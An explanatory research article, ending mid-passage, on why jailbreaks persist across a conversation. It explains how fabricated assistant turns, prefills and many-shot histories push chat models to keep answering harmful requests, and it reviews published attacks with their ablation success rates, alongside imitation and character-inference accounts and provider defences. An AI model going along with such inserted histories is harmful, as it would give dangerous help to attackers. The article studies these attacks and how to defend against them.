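# Fabricated assistant turns as a test of whether jailbreaks persist

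## How a chat model receives its own earlier words

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks appear to keep working after the message that carried them, so that a model that has answered one forbidden request goes on to answer others. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, wrote in the Microsoft post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* that a model that has given out restricted information on one topic often becomes more likely to discuss related ones. He gave no figures for the effect, and the tests in his post scored each forbidden task separately.

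A chat model usually has no record of a conversation apart from its text, and whoever sends the text can often change it. To investigate why jailbreaks persist, an experimenter can therefore write a compliant reply, label it as the model's own, and see what the model does with the next request. This tests whether a reply that somebody else wrote sustains rule-breaking as well as one the model produced. The result may also suggest whether the model continues the pattern of the text before it (the imitation account) or infers from that text what kind of character is speaking (the character-inference account).

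### From messages to a single sequence

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. To represent a conversation, developers use a chat format, a fixed way of writing a list of messages as a single sequence of tokens. The format includes role markers, which are tokens that label each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant.

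OpenAI has published a conversation format called harmony for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Each message consists of a start marker, a header that names the role, a marker for the start of the content, the content, and an end marker. The roles are system, user, assistant, developer (whoever built the application) and tool (a program the model can call). To get a reply, the software starts a new message and writes the assistant's role in the header. The model then generates the rest, ending with a marker that signals the software to stop generating.

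The roles also set the order of priority when instructions conflict. From highest to lowest, they are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. An assistant message therefore has less authority than a user message. If planting a compliant reply in the history makes gpt-oss more willing to break its rules, the reply's authority as an instruction is a poor explanation.

### Why the sender can alter the history

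Programs reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a reply. Most of these interfaces are stateless, so the server does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversation state*, explains that each request for text is independent and that the developer appends the model's previous output to the next request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for the Claude models, with the customer sending the full history every time. According to Microsoft, most providers chose this arrangement because it scales well.

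By the tenth exchange, the customer's computer sends the model nine earlier replies. Under the default arrangement, the customer may have rewritten any of them, and Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as showing the model a sample exchange in the right style, shortening a history that has grown too long, or moving a conversation from one model to another.

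OpenAI uses a knock-knock joke to show how a program sends a conversation's history back to the model. The user opens with "knock knock", the assistant answers "Who's there?", and the user says "Orange." The program sends all three messages, and the model writes the fourth. The middle message is the only assistant turn, which means it is labelled as the model's own, though the model may not have written it.

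An assistant turn such as "Who's there?" is genuine if the model generated it in this conversation and the program returned it unchanged. It is fabricated if a person typed it or edited what the model had written, even if the wording is exactly what the model would have chosen. A foreign turn is a fabricated turn that another model generated, as when a program starts a conversation with one company's model and finishes it with another's. Foreign turns are useful in experiments because they are fluent model prose and lack the oddities of a reply that a person made up. A reply that the same model gave in a different conversation also counts as fabricated, though it may be the hardest kind to tell from a genuine turn. Researchers often call text on-policy if the model generated it in the given context, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else.

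A prefill is the beginning of the reply the model is about to write. Suppose the program follows "Orange." with a fourth message, labeled as the assistant's, that contains only the unfinished reply "Orange". The model then has to continue that reply, presumably with "who?". This position matters a good deal for refusals, because after a complete past turn the model starts a new reply and can open it with a refusal, whatever the earlier turn contained. A prefill already supplies the opening, so the model can refuse only partway through the reply.

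In the last variant, the user quotes the assistant's reply. The user might write, "A moment ago you answered 'Who's there?' Well: orange." The reply is now between the markers of a user message, so the format presents it as something the user has reported. An experiment that moves a reply from an assistant turn into a quotation changes the label but keeps most of the words, so it gives a rough measure of how much the label contributes.

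Published work does not use these terms consistently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses "prefilling" only for text placed in the response before generation starts. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "prefill attack" to any text inserted into the transcript as the assistant's, and tests whether models can recognise it. Anthropic also uses the narrower sense, which is better for questions about persistence because a past turn and an unfinished reply put the model in very different positions.

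### Same tokens, same computation

At each step the model computes

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far and the weights θ, the numbers that training fixed. The formula has no place for the author of x₁ to xₙ. If the model generated "Who's there?" in one conversation and a person typed it in another, and the two histories are the same token for token, then the probabilities for the next token are the same. The same holds for the token after that, and so for the probability of every possible reply.

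A standard language model keeps no trace of having generated a turn rather than received it as typed text. Serving software stores intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid calculating them again, but those results depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point, so typing in the same text produces the same results. The choice of each token also happens outside the network. The network outputs probabilities, a sampling routine draws a token, and that token then enters the network as input, just as a typed token would.

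Copying a jailbroken conversation word for word into a new request therefore can't test whether authorship matters. Any difference between genuine and fabricated turns must come from the text and how well it fits the context.

A genuine turn is sampled from the model's own distribution at that point in the conversation, so the model tends to assign it a fairly high probability. A fabricated turn may be shorter or blunter than what the model would write, use the wrong format, or comply where this model would almost always have refused. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can measure this mismatch by averaging log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the turn. A low average means that the model was unlikely to have written the turn. Whether the mismatch changes what the model does next is an empirical question.

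Real and fabricated histories can also differ outside the assistant turns. In a real jailbroken conversation, the jailbreak stays in the context above the reply it produced. A fabricated history may contain only a plain harmful request and a compliant answer. If the model then breaks more rules in the real conversation than in the fabricated one, the cause may be the jailbreak still in the context rather than who wrote the replies. A clean comparison keeps every user message fixed and replaces only the assistant turns.

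### Where the argument needs care

The argument depends on the two token sequences being identical, and in practice they may not be. The largest complication is that many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI advises developers to drop the earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, except around tool calls, and to replace the marker that stopped generation with the ordinary end marker. A genuine turn therefore returns to the model slightly changed and without the reasoning that led to it. This makes genuine and fabricated turns more alike, since neither includes any reasoning.

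OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it when available. Customers can send this reasoning back but cannot read it. With a GPT-5.6 model, a genuine turn may therefore come with hidden tokens that a fabricated turn lacks, so two histories that look identical on screen can be different inputs.

Anthropic ties the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, to the history that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block of reasoning carries a signature. If the customer has changed any earlier message, the API rejects the request or, if the customer prefers, discards the affected reasoning. Anthropic's stated purpose is to stop anyone from replaying reasoning under different and possibly adversarial instructions. The check is on by default for accounts opened on or after 31 August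 2026. It applies only to reasoning, so an assistant turn without reasoning still passes. The check creates a confound for experimenters, because editing a genuine turn also removes the reasoning attached to later turns.

A smaller issue is that the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way. An API returns the model's reply as text. When that text is sent back with the next request, the software tokenises it again and may not reproduce the tokens the model generated. Fabricated turns are also tokenised from text, so this does not favour either kind of turn. It could mislead a researcher who runs an open model and keeps the original tokens for genuine turns but tokenises fabricated ones from text.

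Numerical noise can also make the replies to two identical requests differ. Computers round their results, so the order in which a server adds numbers affects the total, and that order can depend on which other requests it is handling. The probabilities may therefore differ very slightly and occasionally produce a different token, after which the replies diverge. Most services also sample tokens at random on purpose. Neither effect depends on who wrote the history, but a single pair of replies proves little, so a study needs many samples for each condition.

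Server-side state is a different kind of exception. The model's computation still depends only on the tokens, but the sender can no longer choose all of them.

### What counts as persistence

Persistence is continued rule-breaking on later requests that the model would refuse in a fresh conversation. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge (a person or another model) counts as answered. This rate can overstate persistence because it includes requests that the model would have answered in a fresh conversation. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 55 of 100 follow-up requests after a history full of compliant replies, and 40 of the same 100 when each one opens a new conversation. The history accounts for only 15 percentage points of the 55% success rate.

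The follow-up also has to make sense on its own, so that its refusal rate can be compared with the rate in a fresh conversation. A request to make the previous answer clearer doesn't allow this comparison, because a fresh conversation has no previous answer. The follow-up also can't contain its own jailbreak, or the experiment would measure the effect of that jailbreak instead of the lasting effect of the first. A history of the same length with harmless replies is a useful additional control, because a long conversation might weaken refusals whatever its content.

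### What providers accept

Anthropic still accepts complete past assistant turns that the customer wrote, but only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept prefills. Every other model returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* identifies these as Claude 4.6 and later, plus Claude Mythos Preview. Laravel News, a site for web developers, listed the removal of prefilling among the breaking changes in Claude Opus 4.6. The common forum claim that Anthropic ended prefilling with Opus 4.6 is therefore correct. Neither of the two Anthropic documents gives a reason for the change.

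Among the older models, Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on the platforms it operates, though partners such as cloud companies set their own schedules. Experiments with prefilled replies are increasingly about either old Claude models or other developers' models.

OpenAI lets developers supply both user and assistant messages, and its guide to conversation state does not mention prefills. It can also store the conversation for them, either as a lasting object or as a chain of linked responses. Anthropic introduced a similar feature, message threads, in beta on 2 November, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The server holds the conversation, and each later request sends only the new messages. These features are optional, and developers can still send a history by hand. Microsoft points out that the consumer products Copilot and ChatGPT keep the history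 on their own servers, which prevents the insertion of fabricated assistant turns. For other commercial services, it recommends that the provider sign each history with a secret key and check the signature when the history returns.

Whoever runs an open-weight model assembles the token sequence and can put any text under any role marker, so researchers and attackers can still use every kind of fabricated assistant turn.

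## What imitation and inference about character each predict

The imitation and character-inference accounts overlap more than their names suggest, and some results that seem to support only one are consistent with both.

### Carrying on in the same vein

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the ability that the imitation account relies on. If a prompt contains a few input-output pairs that follow a pattern, and then a new input, the model will often supply the output that fits. For example, given five English words with their French translations and then a sixth English word, it writes the French. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

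On the imitation account, a history of answered harmful requests works like the list of translations. The model could find an earlier passage that resembles the present one and repeat what came next, or it could follow the more abstract rule that an answer comes after whatever the user asks. The abstract rule covers requests on new subjects, so the spread of rule-breaking from one topic to another doesn't rule out imitation.

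### Working out who is speaking

The character-inference account starts from the base model, a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant. Developers can get assistant-like behaviour from a base model by opening the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever a person of that description would say. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the conversation that follows can extend or overwrite this description, so a user can get the model to play a character quite different from the one its designers intended.

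Shanahan and colleagues compare a model playing a character to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. In the same way, the model has a range of possible characters, and each line of dialogue narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally. They also treat the ability to continue a pattern as the basis of role-play, so they don't see imitation and inference about character as rival accounts.

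In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a more definite claim, though they say the idea did not originate with them. Training on large amounts of text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe this later training as an update on evidence. When a developer trains the model to give response y to input x, hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted y gain weight relative to the others. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, so a conversation can shift it further. On this view, a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples in which the assistant complies, is "overwhelming evidence" that the Assistant complies with everything. This explanation would apply equally to a shorter fabricated history. Marks and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and do not test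 it against imitation. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

### Where the accounts coincide

Prediction and inference are hard to separate mathematically. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note that if hidden variables govern a sequence, predicting each element from the earlier ones amounts to Bayesian prediction. A system trained only to continue text may therefore behave as if it were inferring those variables.

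For example, suppose a model that has seen n harmful requests and answered c of them answers the next one with probability (1 + c)/(20 + n). It starts at 5%, and after two compliant turns it reaches 3/22, or about 14%. This rule imitates by counting past answers, but it makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian who assumes that the speaker has a fixed but unknown willingness to comply, and whose initial uncertainty about it follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has an average of 5%. Compliance rates on one kind of request therefore could not show whether a model was counting past answers or inferring the speaker's willingness to comply.

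The hypotheses are about regularities in the text if the model is imitating, and about a speaker's traits if it is inferring character. Traits also affect behaviour that the text has not yet shown.

### An example with stipulated numbers

Suppose that 1% of speakers are rule-breakers, who comply with harmful requests 90% of the time, and that ordinary speakers comply 5% of the time. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

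odds after the turn = odds before the turn × P(turn | rule-breaker) / P(turn | ordinary speaker).

The odds that the speaker is a rule-breaker start at 1 to 99. A compliant turn multiplies them by 18 (0.90/0.05), which raises the probability to about 15%. A second compliant turn multiplies the odds by 18 again. The chance that the speaker will answer the next request is the average of 90% for a rule-breaker and 5% for anyone else, weighted by the probability of each.

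| Earlier turns | Probability of a rule-breaker | Chance of answering the next harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6% |
| One compliant | 15% | 18% |
| Two compliant | 77% | 70% |
| Three compliant | 98% | 89% |
| Two compliant, then one refusal | 26% | 27% |

With these numbers, most of the change comes at the second fabricated turn, so an experiment that inserted only one might show a modest effect and miss the large one.

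A model that followed this rule and wrote all its own replies would not comply more often on average as the conversation went on. It would comply with the first and second requests at the same rate, about 6%. Most of its compliance would come from a few conversations, and in the rest it would become slightly less likely to comply after each refusal. Fabricating a compliant turn puts every conversation on the path that only about 6% would otherwise have taken.

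Now suppose the reader of the conversation thinks, before seeing the reply, that there is a 50% chance that somebody inserted it. An inserted reply would be compliant whatever the assistant's character. The factor becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95/0.525 ≈ 1.8.

The probability of a rule-breaker stays below 2%, and the chance of an answer to the next request is 6.5%, compared with 18% for a reader with no suspicion. A 10% suspicion reduces the factor from 18 to about 6.

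Suspicion also limits the effect of repetition. Without suspicion, two compliant turns give a combined factor of 324. If the reader assumes that one person wrote either all of the earlier replies or none of them, the combined factor at 10% suspicion never exceeds about 8, however many turns the history contains. At 50% suspicion, a second compliant turn adds nothing.

Equal persistence after genuine and fabricated turns counts against the hypothesis that the model both infers character and discounts turns it did not write. It does not by itself favour imitation, because a reader who infers character and does not suspect fabrication also multiplies the odds by 18 in both cases. If the two turns are identical token for token, the model can't respond to them differently.

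Unequal persistence is also consistent with both explanations. A fabricated turn that reads oddly may be weak evidence about the speaker's character, and it may also be a poor pattern to imitate.

### Easier to enter than to leave

In the example above, an ordinary speaker refuses 95% of the time and a rule-breaker 10%, so a refusal divides the odds that the speaker is a rule-breaker by 9.5. A single refusal after two compliant turns reduces that probability from 77% to 26%. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) gives a reason to expect a much slower recovery.

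The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo's main claim is that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. One reason is that rules tend to appear in text alongside people breaking them. Another is that once a character's traits are specified, reversing them takes little extra information. The later post *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates this claim from a second one, which it names the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture. The conjecture is the part that bears on persistence, because it proposes that the rule-breaking character is an attractor, a state the model tends to fall into and then stays in.

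Nardo's argument for it is that a rule-breaker may pretend to be well behaved, but a well-behaved character has no reason to pretend to be a rule-breaker, so bad behaviour is compatible only with the rule-breaker. Suppose the rule-breaker complies with half of all requests and refuses the rest as cover, while the ordinary speaker complies with one in a thousand. A compliant turn now multiplies the odds of a rule-breaker by 500, which raises the probability from 1% to 83%. A refusal after that only halves the odds, leaving the probability at 72%. It takes nine refusals to return to 1%, whereas in the first example two refusals more than cancel one compliant turn. If the ordinary speaker never complied, no number of refusals would bring the probability back to 1%.

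The number of refusals needed to cancel a compliant turn depends on both assumptions. If the rule-breaker pretends to be an ordinary speaker, and ordinary speakers comply 5% of the time, it takes four. If ordinary speakers comply only once in a thousand requests but the rule-breaker rarely refuses, it takes three. So a refusal should do less to restore good behaviour in a model that almost never complies in a fresh conversation, provided that the model has learned to expect rule-breakers to pretend.

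The post's evidence is thin. Nardo points to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became rude or rebellious and never returned to being polite. These conversations came from a list of the chatbot's bad behaviour, which is unlikely to include recoveries. One commenter thought the reported examples of quick collapse were cherry-picked. Nardo also describes a jailbreak after which further forbidden claims took almost no effort to obtain, but gives no success rates and no comparison with fresh conversations.

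Other commenters disputed that collapse is inevitable. Suppose Luigi always outputs A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and each is equally likely at the start. Every A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%, however long the conversation lasts. A defender replied that a model can read only a limited amount of text. With a window of ten outputs, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, while a single B eliminates Luigi. If Waluigi then keeps producing B, the model eventually gets stuck as Waluigi. Nardo agreed that the memory limit favours the bad character but conceded that the transition is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

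This dispute is mostly about whether a model will drift into the bad character on its own. A fabricated turn puts the model in that character directly, and in a short experiment the whole conversation fits in the context window. The result then depends on how strongly a refusal counts as evidence against the bad character, and the objection does not refute that part of Nardo's argument.

### Actions as evidence

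The calculations so far treat a compliant turn as something the reader observes. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should not treat its own output this way. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Every opened box in the records contains the prize.

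Now the model has to choose. It has no information, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The correct probability is still one half. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box the model chose. The mistake is to use P(θ | a), which is 1 when θ = a, where the model should use

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

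The notation do(a) means that something set the action without regard to θ. Such an action is an intervention and carries no information about what came before it. A model that treats its own actions as evidence about θ makes a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the same argument to a model trained on the trades of an expert who had private information. When the model imitates the expert, it predicts a profit from any trade it makes, as if that trade were also based on private information.

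The error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. The model then imitated the expert for twenty rounds without being told which machine was best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs shown when it treated its own choices as evidence, but found the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the tendency to repeat an early choice looks a lot like persistence after a jailbreak.

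They extend the rule to language models, where tokens from the user count as observations and tokens the model generated count as interventions. In the numerical example, the rule removes the factor of 18, so the probability of a rule-breaker stays at 1% after any number of compliant turns. Under this rule, persistence that came from inference about character would be a self-delusion.

Ortega and colleagues consider hidden facts about the task or about the experts whose behaviour the model imitates, such as an expert's intention or emotional state. Their argument requires the action to be independent of the hidden fact, as the random choice of box was independent of the prize. A model's actions are often not independent of its own character. If its weights make it inclined to comply, that inclination helped to produce the compliant turn, so the turn is ordinary evidence of the inclination,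 just as a man who finds himself shouting at a waiter learns something about his temper.

For a lasting disposition of this kind, the rule is reversed. The model's own output is evidence of the disposition, while a turn that somebody else inserted is an intervention, because the disposition did not produce it. The ideal reader would update on genuine turns and ignore fabricated ones. A reader who already knew the disposition would learn nothing about it from either, which agrees with the finding by Ortega and colleagues that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction once the hidden variable is known.

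The role-play picture instead predicts that genuine and fabricated turns will have the same effect, unless the text suggests that someone else wrote the assistant's lines. In twenty questions, there was no object before the answers, so the answers can't be evidence of one, but they still have to constrain what follows. If the model treated its answers as interventions, it would end the game by naming an object that contradicted them. Ortega and colleagues note that if an action comes before the hidden variable and helps determine it, then choosing the action fixes the variable, and P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ | a). Similarly, if a character is made up as the dialogue goes along, a compliant line shapes it regardless of who typed the line.

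So the rule that a model's own actions are not evidence does not apply to its character in general. Whether a fabricated turn should count as evidence depends on whether "character" means a stable disposition of the trained model or a role the conversation creates. Marks and colleagues allow for some of each, since training produces a distribution over Assistants and the conversation narrows it.

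A model can discount fabricated turns only if it can distinguish them from its own. It receives its own tokens in the same form as tokens from others, and Ortega and colleagues argue that separating the two would require a different kind of training. The text itself may help the model tell them apart, since *From Simulation to Enaction* found that models trained as assistants continue their own text with less uncertainty than text from other models.

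### Observations that would separate the accounts

Transfer to a different kind of request can help distinguish character inference from imitation if the later behaviour has no precedent in the history. After several answered questions about fraud, a model that answers a question about weapons could still be copying the abstract pattern of request and answer. If the model also became ruder, or began to describe itself as malicious, it would have no such pattern to copy. Marks and colleagues report this kind of spread in training, where models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, presumably because a malicious character would do both. Character inference predicts a similar spread within a conversation, unless the inferred character is lax only about fraud.

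A related test adds an innocent explanation for the compliant turns. Marks and colleagues describe a training method called inoculation prompting, in which the user's message explicitly asks for the insecure code. The model trains on essentially the same code but no longer becomes broadly malicious, since writing what the user asked for is little evidence of the writer's motives. If a fabricated history works by providing evidence about character, it should also have less effect when the context gives a legitimate reason for each reply. If the model is imitating the earlier turns, the explanation should matter little, because the pattern to continue is nearly the same. The model might also infer from the added context that the later request is illegitimate, so the experiment would need a control with the same context but no compliant turns.

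If the model infers character and can detect insertions, turns that look inserted should influence it less. To distinguish this from weaker imitation, the experimenter must make the insertion more obvious without making the turn a worse example. A notice elsewhere in the conversation that somebody edited the history would do this, because it leaves the compliant turn unchanged. If persistence fell after a true notice and also after a false one placed above genuine turns, the model would be responding to apparent authorship. If the model didn't discount the turns, the result would be much less informative, because the model might infer character without suspecting an insertion, or treat the role as whatever the transcript makes it.

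A compliant answer is little evidence about the assistant's character if it is moved from an assistant message to a user message, so on the inference account most of its effect should disappear. Crude copying would be largely unaffected because the words are still there. However, a model that has learned which patterns belong to which role would also respond less, without inferring anything about a speaker. The comparison can therefore rule out indiscriminate copying but can't establish character inference. It is easier to interpret with models that don't give user messages more authority than assistant messages, because otherwise the move also changes the text's authority.

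Different versions of each account predict different amounts of recovery after a refusal. If the model copies the most recent example, one refusal should restore refusals almost completely. Under the counting rule from earlier, the figure falls only from 14% after two compliant turns to 13% after a refusal. In the first Bayesian example it falls from 70% to 27%, and in the example with the pretending rule-breaker it falls much less. These figures depend on the assumed numbers, so a recovery curve is most useful alongside the model's compliance rates in fresh conversations and after one, two and three compliant turns. Together, these measurements limit the choice of numbers.

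The experimenter has to insert the same refusal into every conversation. If the experimenter instead waits for the model to refuse on its own, the conversations that contain a refusal will tend to be those with requests the model was already likely to refuse, so they will seem to show recovery even if the refusal had no effect. However, an inserted refusal is also a fabricated turn, and a model that discounts fabricated compliance may discount it too.

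## Studies in which only fabricated turns are added

Most experiments with fabricated turns come from people designing jailbreaks. The attacker writes an exchange in which the model appears to have broken a rule, though it has not yet broken any, and sends this as the conversation history with a further request. Because the designers mainly want a high success rate, the most useful evidence is in their ablations, experiments that remove one part of an attack to see how much it contributed.

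### One invented reply

Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed ablations in *Response Attack*. Their attack consists of a harmful request reworded to look legitimate, an invented reply that at least partly answers it, and a follow-up that asks for more. A separate, uncensored model writes all three messages, so the invented reply is a foreign turn.

They tested eight models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The headline success rate of 94.8% allows up to three attempts per request. With the single attempt allowed in the ablations, the full attack succeeds about 79% of the time.

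| What the model received | Average success over eight models |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, invented reply, follow-up | 78.8% |
| Invented reply and follow-up, no first request | 75.6% |
| The full attack as plain text in one user message | 74.8% |
| Original request, invented reply, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| Reworded request, one sentence of consent, follow-up | 40.5% |

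When Miao and colleagues removed both the invented reply and the follow-up, leaving only the reworded request, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83.5% to 52.5%. The 31-point drop measures the combined effect of the two turns, and some of it may come from asking a second time in different words. Testing a harmless reply in the same position, followed by a similar request, would have shown how much the harmful reply contributed.

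A second ablation kept the invented reply but built the conversation from the original, undisguised request. Success averaged 57.2%, compared with 48.5% for the reworded request alone, and Miao and colleagues conclude that the injected context is the main driver of the attack. These two versions differ in two ways, since one lacks the rewording and the other lacks the history, so it is clearer to compare each with the full attack. Adding the history to a reworded request raises success by 30 points, and rewording the request when the history is present raises it by 22. The 9-point gap between the two versions is the difference between these gains.

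The invented reply matters a good deal, but whether it matters more than rewording the request depends on the model and on how much the reply contains. The invented reply alone did better than rewording alone on six of the eight models. On GPT-4.1, however, it succeeded 20% of the time, against 51% for rewording alone, and GPT-4o showed a small difference in the same direction. Rewording alone also did better when the invented reply was only an outline, averaging 48.5% against 29.9% for the outline without rewording.

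The fourth combination, the original request with no history, is missing from the ablations. Without it, the ablations can't show how much an invented reply adds to a plain harmful request, which is the figure a study of persistence most needs.

### Content, consent and the assistant label

A fabricated reply both shows the assistant agreeing to help and puts harmful material in front of the model. Miao and colleagues came close to separating the two when they replaced the full reply with a single sentence of agreement. The success rate fell to 40.5%, lower than with no history at all, which suggests that apparent agreement isn't enough on its own to raise it.

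However, the follow-up was written to build on a detailed answer that was no longer there. A model asked for alternatives to a method nobody has described may reply vaguely, which would not score a 5. The result is good evidence that this attack needs the content of the detailed answer, but weaker evidence that consent has no effect.

Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack suggests that a fabricated turn in which the assistant consents can work when the user's follow-up fits it. The fabricated turn discusses a sensitive subject and offers restricted material without including it. The user then accepts the offer, so the model has to supply the material. The researchers tried 11 tasks up to five times each and checked the outputs by hand. Most tasks succeeded on the first attempt, and the attack failed on every task only against the two Llama 2 models.

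The study had no condition without the invented history, though, and some models might have written the fight scene or the foul-mouthed rant about inflation anyway. It also counted a task as successful if any of five attempts worked, which favours the attack. A model that complies 20% of the time in a fresh conversation would be counted as jailbroken about 67% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

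The table's third row is more directly relevant to character inference. Miao and colleagues put the whole exchange into one user message without marking who said what, and the success rate fell only from 78.7% to 74.8%. (The full attack's rate is given elsewhere as 78.8%, presumably because of rounding.) Adding written speaker labels made almost no difference (74.6%). If character inference explained the reply's effect, most of that effect should have disappeared.

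The loss was about 10 points on GPT-4o and 13 on Llama 3 8B, but the score rose slightly on GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B with the unlabelled text. The assistant label may therefore affect some models. A passage that answers a question reads like a reply even without a label, and a model could treat it as one. But the simplest explanation for most of the effect is that harmful material anywhere in the context makes it easier to get more, whoever appears to have written it.

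Literal copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Miao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the fabricated replies using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, and found scores of about 0.11 for sequences of up to four words. In the AAAI conference version, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this as proof that the model produced new harmful content. In the extended version, they are more careful and note that paraphrase or a difference in length could also give a low score. Some of the successes may therefore be the attacker's own material reworded.

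### An assistant that claims never to refuse

If the model infers a character from earlier assistant turns, a turn that openly describes a rule-breaking character should be especially effective. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes such turns in two attacks. One asks the model to continue an invented partial answer, and the other gives the model a word-substitution task before the harmful answer. Both attacks replace the system message, insert two exchanges in which the assistant says it will never refuse, and include an inadequate answer that the user then criticises.

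Meng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested three models on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Removing the exchanges about never refusing lowered the success rate of the partial-answer attack on Llama 3 8B from 57% to 37%, but changed success rates by less than 3 points in the other five cases. Removing the inadequate answer and its criticism usually lowered success rates more. The same attack on Llama 3 8B fell to 14%, and the word-substitution attack on Llama 2 fell from 47% to 11%.

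This result may be weaker evidence against character inference than it seems. The replacement system message already told the model that it must always answer, so two more exchanges to the same effect may have been redundant. When two parts of an attack have the same effect, removing either one alone can make both seem unimportant. To test the self-description properly, the researchers would have needed to add it to a plain request or remove it together with the system message.

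### Removing refusals from the history

Two studies start with real conversations and remove the model's resistance from them. They test whether an earlier refusal makes the next one more likely, as both accounts predict.

*Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) splits a harmful question into fragments across several messages and asks the model to answer the reassembled question on a cue. When a model refused after the last fragment but before the cue, Yang and colleagues replaced the refusal with a short neutral reply inviting the user to continue, then sent the cue. The inserted turn contained no harmful information and did not show the assistant breaking a rule.

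They describe the improvement as slight, and for most models it was. The success rate per attempt rose by about 2 percentage points or less on Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and did not change on Llama 3.1 70B. On GPT-4o it rose from 66.8% to 86.3%. These averages include every conversation, but only those with a refusal at that point were edited. If a model seldom refused there, few of its conversations were edited, so a small change in its average doesn't mean that the refusals had little effect where they occurred.

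The large gain on GPT-4o is also hard to interpret. Replacing the refusal removes an example of refusing from the history, but it also adds another attempt to a failing attack. A fair control would leave the refusal in place and send the same cue. Yang and colleagues compare the edited conversations only with the ordinary attack.

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, argue that refusals and safety warnings in the history make later refusals more likely. Their attack approaches a forbidden goal through a series of questions, revising the remaining questions as it goes. If the model keeps refusing a question, the attack drops that exchange. If the model answers, another model removes any warnings from the answer and rewrites the rest to read smoothly. They support the general claim only with example conversations, but they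 also measured the effect of the editing on 50 requests.

With a fixed series of questions, editing the history changed the success rate by −2 to +14 points across six models, with an average gain of 6. When the attack also included revising the questions, the rate rose for all six models, again by about 6 points on average. Each request counts for 2 points, so most of the differences for individual models amount to a few requests and could be due to chance. The rate rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which makes a small real effect more likely, although the comparisons aren't independent because they use the same requests.

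The editing removes refusals and warnings, shortens the history, and may make the answers more direct. The results fit the claim that earlier caution leads to later caution, but they don't establish which of these changes was responsible. They also suggest that the effect is modest compared with that of choosing better questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, revising the questions raised success from 34% to 74%, while editing the history alone raised it to 48%.

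### Hundreds of invented exchanges

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used many invented exchanges rather than a single tailored reply. In each exchange an assistant answered a harmful question, and the real request came at the end of the long prompt. A handful of exchanges had little effect on the models they tested, but the success rate rose steadily as the number of exchanges grew into the hundreds.

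They found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply followed a power law in the number of exchanges n:

−log P(harmful reply) ≈ C·n^(−α) + K.

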